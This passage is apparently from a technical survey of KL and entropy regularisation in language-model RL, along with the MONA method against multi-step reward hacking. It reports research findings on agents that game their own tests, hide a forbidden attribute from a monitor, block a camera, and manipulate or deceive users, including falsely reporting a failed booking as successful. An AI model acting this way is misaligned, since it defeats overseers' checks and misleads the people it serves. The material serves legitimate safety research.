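The two placements thus lead to different policies, but the loss version does not follow the gradient of any objective. In the left-right example, suppose the behaviour on the right is also trainable. The push on p does not depend on that behaviour, but the push on the behaviour grows with p, because the model visits the state on the right more often. No single function has both pushes as its partial derivatives. Discounted policy gradients that omit the γᵗ factor have the same defect.

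A penalty included in the return also grows with episode length. An agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens accumulates 100 nats. With β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.1, but with β = 0.02 it is 2, twice the reward for a working patch. The expected penalty at each step is never negative, so it creates a bias toward early termination.

### Entropy bonuses

Entropy, H(s) = −Σₐ π(a∣s) log π(a∣s), measures how random a policy is in a state. An entropy bonus, which keeps an agent exploring, can go in the same two places as the KL penalty, because KL(s) = log n − H(s) when the reference chooses uniformly among n actions.

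Suppose an agent can go left, which ends the episode, or right, which leads to a choice among four actions, and all five paths earn the same reward. An entropy bonus in the loss makes each choice uniform separately, so the agent goes right half the time. With the bonus in the return, the agent maximises H(p) + p log 4, where p is the probability of going right. It then goes right 80% of the time and takes each of the five paths with probability 0.2. This is a maximum-causal-entropy policy, which takes later randomness into account. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on what the agent has seen so far.

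An entropy bonus and a KL penalty for diverging from a uniform reference differ only by log n, where n is the number of actions. In one step this difference is a constant, so both have the same best policy. Over several steps it accumulates at each step, so the total depends on the episode's length. An entropy bonus in the return favours long episodes, while the KL penalty favours short ones.

### Correct values and wrong gradients

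Computing the exact divergence for one token requires summing over the whole vocabulary, which typically has 130,000 to 260,000 tokens (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*). Most code estimates it from the sampled token instead. The table shows three common estimators, where w = π_ref/π for that token. In the example, the reference model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The gradients are with respect to the log-odds of the first action.

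| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | – | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| K1 | −log w | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | ½(log w)² | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | w − 1 − log w | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

The policy affects an average in two ways. It determines how often each action occurs, and it also enters the number computed for that action. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the second effect, while putting the estimate in the reward captures only the first. For K1, the second effect averages to zero, so K1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. K3 also has the correct average value, but as a loss it has the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence in the other direction. In the reward, the K3 penalty has the wrong sign in this example and pushes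 the policy further from the reference.

These errors occur even with a single action. Tang and Munos show that using K3 in the loss leads to the same policy as the exact penalty when there is no task reward, but to a different one when there is. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two penalties pull the policy toward the reference. For an answer 100 times as likely as under the reference, the correct weight is log 100, or 4.6, while K3 gives 0.99. For an answer 100 times less likely, the correct weight is −4.6, while K3 gives −99.

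Liu and colleagues also prove that K2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as K1 in the reward. Their proof treats the whole answer as one action, and the distinction matters. For two tokens,

½(ρ₁ + ρ₂)² = ½ρ₁² + ½ρ₂² + ρ₁ρ₂

Code that applies K2 to each token separately omits the product ρ₁ρ₂. The gradient of this product contains ρ₂ · ∇log π(a₁∣s₁), which is the effect of the first token on the later penalty. The equivalence therefore holds when K2 is applied to the whole answer, but not when it is summed over tokens.

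### Comparisons in language-model training

Tang and Munos traced the mistaken use of estimators as losses to the published pseudocode for GRPO and to two open-source training libraries. They then tested its effects on Llama models. In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with a reward and stayed near its reference. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, while K1 in the loss gave the worst. In the second test, the 8B model started far from a 70B model and had to imitate it by minimising the divergence between them. K3 made little progress. A correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, and a gradient that included the future term reduced it faster, a comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the dropped term.

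Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths with K1 and K3 in each position.

| Configuration | Unbiased gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable at some settings |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

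K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. With β = 0.05, its average relative lead for Qwen was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions outside the training topic, compared with 16% and 4% for Llama. The two configurations differ in both the direction of the divergence and the future term, so the lead cannot be attributed to either difference alone. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct, also gave better models than adding it to the loss alone.

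Yao and colleagues found that K1 in the reward made GRPO collapse at all three model sizes they tried. Their result probably differs from Shah and colleagues' because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which Shah and colleagues did not do in these runs. When every attempt in a group fails, that division cancels β, as it cancelled the size of the prediction bonus in the Dark Room study. Yao and colleagues give the more general reason that the division rescales the penalty by a factor that depends on the task's success rate.

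Their remedy, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the task reward alone, then subtracts β(ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + …) from the weight of token t. The table shows their results as the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 16 tries, averaged over six sets of maths problems.

| Penalty | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| K3 in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
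| K1 in the reward, before normalisation | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO leads by a wide margin on the largest model and trails slightly on the middle one. It changes both the estimator and the future term.

Zhang and Ba argue the opposite, that the penalty for reasoning models and agents belongs in the loss, token by token, because long outputs make the future term unhelpful when the reward is reliable. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method that penalises whole answers, averaged 10.6% over seven question sets, while GRPO averaged 31.2%. These are two complete methods, so the gap is weak evidence about where the penalty belongs. Other changes to the penalty improved on GRPO. Letting the reference slowly follow the model raised the average to 34.8%, and computing most of each token's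 divergence exactly, in the direction KL(π_ref, π), raised it to 42.3%.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also tested the full gradient and found that the added complexity brought no measurable gain. In a long answer, the future term sums thousands of noisy log ratios, so the noise it adds can outweigh the bias it removes.

Summing the penalty over tokens can also affect which parts of its output a model changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training in which the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The penalty applies at many tokens if the model changes its reasoning, but at only a few if it changes just the final answer. The model can therefore converge on one answer without reasoning better and receive only a small penalty.

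### Agents and tool outputs

The penalty should exclude tool outputs. The environment produces them with the same probability whichever model is acting, so their true log ratio is log 1 = 0. If the code runs both models over the tool's text, it instead computes log[π(o∣h)/π_ref(o∣h)], which measures how much better the trained model predicts that text than the reference model does. Penalizing this quantity discourages the agent from learning to predict its environment. Even K1 in the loss then has a systematic effect, because the model did not generate the text and the gradient no longer averages to zero.

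*A²TGPO* (2026) and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) both mask environment tokens out of the training loss, as Zhang and Ba's GRPO baseline does. When the penalty is in the reward, the code must also exclude those tokens from the penalty sum, or their log ratios will be included in the returns for the agent's earlier actions.

Little evidence exists on how the penalty's placement affects agents that act over many turns. The controlled comparisons above use single answers, where the future term reflects only the model's own later text. When a tool or user is involved, an early action can also lead to situations where the trained and reference models differ much more, so the term could matter more.

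*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) keeps a penalty with β = 0.02 for agents that operate a computer, but measures divergence from the model that generated the current attempts. Such a penalty can limit the size of each update, but it does not stop slow drift over many updates. In this setup it should have almost no effect, because the update is computed before the model has changed, when the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

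### Dropping the penalty

Many developers now train without a penalty, though there seems to be no count of them. *DAPO* removed it, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* dropped it for multi-turn agents after finding no significant benefit. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, a training library, appears to have removed its KL loss entirely. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised average reasoning scores by 2.4 points on one model and 1.9 on another. Shah and colleagues also got their best result on a code-reasoning task without a penalty.

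The argument for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program checks the answer, because there is no reward model to exploit and the penalty restricts exploration. The main reason to keep it is stability. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. When Shah and colleagues trained on attempts from a model several updates old, training became unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it. In *MAGNIFIED* (2026), which trains a model to plan vehicle motion, removing the penalty made both planning and imitation worse.

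Developers who keep the penalty have also changed it. ProRL (Liu and colleagues) uses K2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the model, so the penalty never grows large enough to block progress. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the importance ratio between the current and the older model, which makes the gradient for each token unbiased. This correction applies to each token separately, so it still leaves out the effect of an early action on later divergence. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that each form of the penalty needs when the attempts come from an older model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 on whole answers because K3 contains an exponential of the log ratio that becomes unstable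 at that scale.

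## Reward hacking that needs several steps

A KL penalty discourages large changes in behaviour whether they are good or bad. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that distance from the reference model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, and they restrict the training horizon instead. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through behaviour that the designer would not want. They call a hack multi-step if the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own.

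### How a safe reward becomes unsafe

Suppose the coding agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. The first reward is a reviewer's score for the tests, and the second is the share of those tests that the program passes.

| Tests | Reviewer's score | Share passed | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Trivial | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

Training each action only on its own reward (myopic optimization) favours thorough tests. Ordinary multi-step training also credits the tests with the score that the program earns later, so it favours trivial ones. If the task had only one action, there would be no later reward, so ordinary and myopic training would have the same objective.

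Lowering γ is a poor remedy. Trivial tests have the higher return whenever γ is above 0.125, but in the earlier bug example, running the tests before patching has the higher return only when γ is above 0.75. No single γ gives good behaviour on both tasks, because discounting weakens the incentive to plan ahead whether the plan is useful or harmful.

### Immediate reward plus approval

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state s, training looks for the action a that maximises

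r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training passes no later reward or approval back to the action. In practice, the code splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

With γ = 0 and no approval, the agent in the bug example never runs the tests, because running them gets a reward of 0 and patching immediately gets 0.6. If the overseer expects the test output to be worth 0.8, running the tests gets 0.8 in approval, so the agent runs them first. In the test-writing task, the overseer gives trivial tests no approval because it sees no use in them. Writing them would still raise the next reward, but training does not credit that reward to the action of writing them. In a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call planning that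 comes from the overseer's approval "foresight-via-reward" and ordinary planning, learned from later rewards, "foresight-via-optimization".

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy with the highest total reward, so myopic training can in principle solve long tasks, much as it can with an ideal potential in reward shaping. But in the test-writing task, an approval that perfectly predicted the reward would give trivial tests 1.0 and teach the agent the hack. Safety therefore depends on the overseer approving what looks useful for the real goal, which may differ from what will score well.

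A second theorem shows that if an overseer knows only how well some expert would do after each action, an agent trained with MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert in every state. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert.

A third result is that MONA limits what the agent has a reason to influence. In ordinary training, an action can raise the objective through any later state or reward, but under MONA it can do so only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by setting up a situation where a later reward is easy to get. Chat training that scores one reply at a time, which Knox and colleagues described as γ = 0, comes close to MONA if the raters consider what each reply leads to.

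### Three test environments

Two of the environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and have two steps per episode. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward counted towards the first action.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the program. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness but did not score how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program, so a small rise in the pass rate could outweigh a large fall in test quality. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

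Both agents improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. A later program returned a constant, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents received more of the reward they were optimising than the MONA agents but did worse on hidden tests. The MONA agents also tried such hacks during training, but the updates did not reinforce them.

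The second environment tests for hidden signalling. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for not matching it, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.4.

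The ordinary agent scored close to the maximum of 1, while its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Its summaries conveyed the nationality in a form the monitor did not flag. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply. MONA's agent scored about 0.4 and was unaffected by the change. Each result covers five runs.

The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded open mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. To check whether the hack needed two steps, they also gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the first version of the hack needed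 little coordination. Later, the agent did much better with its own summaries than the copy did.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer sequences. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid pushes two boxes towards a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the published PPO runs.

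| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The approval in this environment was far better than a real overseer could supply, because it came from the exact values of a policy that already behaved as intended. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added noise to it and varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. Some intermediate horizon gave good results even when the noise was large. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less often than with very noisy approval.

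In another run, the agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA must therefore change what training reinforces, not just make the hack harder to find, because this agent was already using it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to automate approval is to let another model finish the task and base the approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, with a frozen model making the decision from each summary, and the hack came back. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, even though training was still myopic and the agent never coordinated with its later self.

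They rank ways of forming the approval from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action is to the agent | Rules out plans that the overseer cannot follow |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
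| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

By this ranking, one-step training alone doesn't make a method safe. IterPO trains single replies on values fitted to what followed in recorded conversations. Those values include any later score that a reply made easy to get, so IterPO belongs near the bottom of the table.

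### Costs and objections

MONA's agents can use only the foresight that the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Rejecting such a move in Go would have no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. MONA makes more sense when a surprising high score could equally mean that the reward is wrong.

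It also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming environment, an agent could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some runs, though the length penalty removed any net gain in reward. They argue that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and can do less damage, if the developer keeps the steps small. Even one permitted step might be too large for a very capable agent.

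MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. The first move of a hack might look good on its own, and a model might pursue a long-term goal that this training never rewarded. Extending the horizon by a few steps has unpredictable effects. In one small example, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

Another objection from readers of the blog post was that an agent trained on an overseer's approval would learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. Farquhar and colleagues reply that with agents of modest ability, most errors would be temporary. An overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. They would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, a small and deliberate exception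 to the rule against using outcomes.

Another reader asked whether the overseer could simply choose the actions. The reply was that scores on the true goal rose during training in both language-model environments, so the agents learned something beyond what the starting model could do. This argument is more convincing for the loan task than for programming, where the instruction to write bad code had weakened the agent but not the judge.

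Farquhar and colleagues say companies had not adopted such a simple method because reward hacking was not yet serious and ordinary training usually earns more of the reward a company can measure. In the paper, they recommend improving monitoring first for current systems, but warn against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary multi-step training because the agent may learn to evade the monitor.

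### Follow-up work

Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent did no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails the task has few chances to hack it. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had a single run. Longer training could restore the intended behaviour or bring the hack back.

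Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes myopic training with approval among its options for limiting how hard a system optimises. It acknowledges that the method lowers performance and that a very powerful agent could exploit the approval itself. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested these options in frontier systems, with the notable exception of myopic training with approval. The published tests of that method still consist of two-step tasks and a small grid.

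### Influence on the user

In a conversation, the user is part of the state that the model's actions change. Training a model on later ratings gives it an incentive both to find out what the user needs and to change what the user will approve of. Suppose one user makes an ambiguous request, another describes a bad plan, and they rate the replies as follows.

| Reply | Rating now | Rating next turn | Total |
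|---|---|---|---|
| Guess what the request means | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Warn against the plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Encourage the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Rewarding each reply separately favours the guess over the question and the warning over the encouragement. Rewarding the whole conversation reverses both preferences, the second because a user who has adopted the plan is happier with the help that follows. The question earns more than the guess when γ is above 0.5, and the encouragement earns more than the warning when γ is above 0.33, so in this example any γ that makes questions worthwhile also rewards persuasion.

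*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem for content recommenders. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what users like, or by changing users until they are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it. Myopic training can hide the incentive to change users, but Krueger and colleagues found that setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not always hide it.

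They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and cooperation suggests that the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation. Plain policy-gradient agents with γ = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still trained with γ = 0. The selection step favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them in a good position.

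Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, also failed in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no selection. If the agent mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, its estimate for cooperation includes reward produced by the previous move.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Learners can be moved between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the small game but did not work well in the recommender. A chatbot developer could recreate the selection effect by training on single replies and then keeping the version that retains the most users.

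### What whole-conversation rewards teach

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, measured the benefits of a longer horizon. For each candidate reply, they simulated the next few turns with a language model playing the user, then scored the conversation. The score combined task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer higher-scoring replies. The table shows results with simulated users.

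| Task and measure | Original model | Original model, told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths, accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

On the document task, Wu and colleagues used the same score throughout and varied only how many turns it covered. Scoring the immediate reply alone worked worse than simulating one to three further turns and scoring those too. One coding request shows why. The user wanted a function to split a text file into words but left several details open. One reply guessed the details and produced wrong code, and another asked about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the wrong code higher, while the longer-horizon reward scored the questions much higher.

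On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM also responded to ambiguous ones with a request for clarification more often than the original model did (52.8% compared with 16.3%). But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%, so it also made more unnecessary requests. In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

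In this experiment, the model could gain little reward by changing what users wanted, because each simulated user had a fixed goal and the task score compared the result with a reference solution chosen before the conversation began. The engagement rating was easier to game, but it was only part of the reward.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on a reward without such an anchor, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one two-turn environment, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. In another environment, a booking tool fails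 without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic for users to have a good experience after a harmful choice, but argue that a small group of users who do might be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In a simulated therapy environment, they set only 2% of users to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved normally with the rest. Filtering the training data with a language-model judge helped in some environments but led to subtler manipulation in others.

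The therapy conversations had a single turn, so the multi-step horizon does not explain all of these results. When a user already wants encouragement, giving it earns a high rating at once. Only the advice environment clearly requires the model to change the user first and benefit later. Williams and colleagues did not train a myopic version in that environment, so how much the horizon contributed is unknown.

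Other work also finds harm without a long horizon. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, single-turn and multi-turn training both produced tricks such as asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings of the next reply reward agreement and validation at the expense of users' longer-term well-being. Replies that each please the user can add up to a harmful conversation even if training credits none of them with later rewards.

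Long-term signals may also be too weak for a model to learn much from them. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a model's predictions of whether users would keep returning differed little between candidate replies. In simulated dialogues, directly optimising those predictions raised predicted retention less than half as much as optimising a mixture of 26 signals. The short-term signals also caused problems; for instance, rewarding longer messages from the user increased distress and brooding.

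MONA suggests a way to keep the clarifying questions without rewarding persuasion. An overseer can see why a question is useful before the user replies, and can refuse to approve a reply that encourages a bad plan, even if the user would be grateful for it. In the tutoring experiment by Lang and colleagues, training on complete conversations clearly beat a reply-by-reply baseline that was close to non-myopic approval, which suggests that using such approval could reduce performance.
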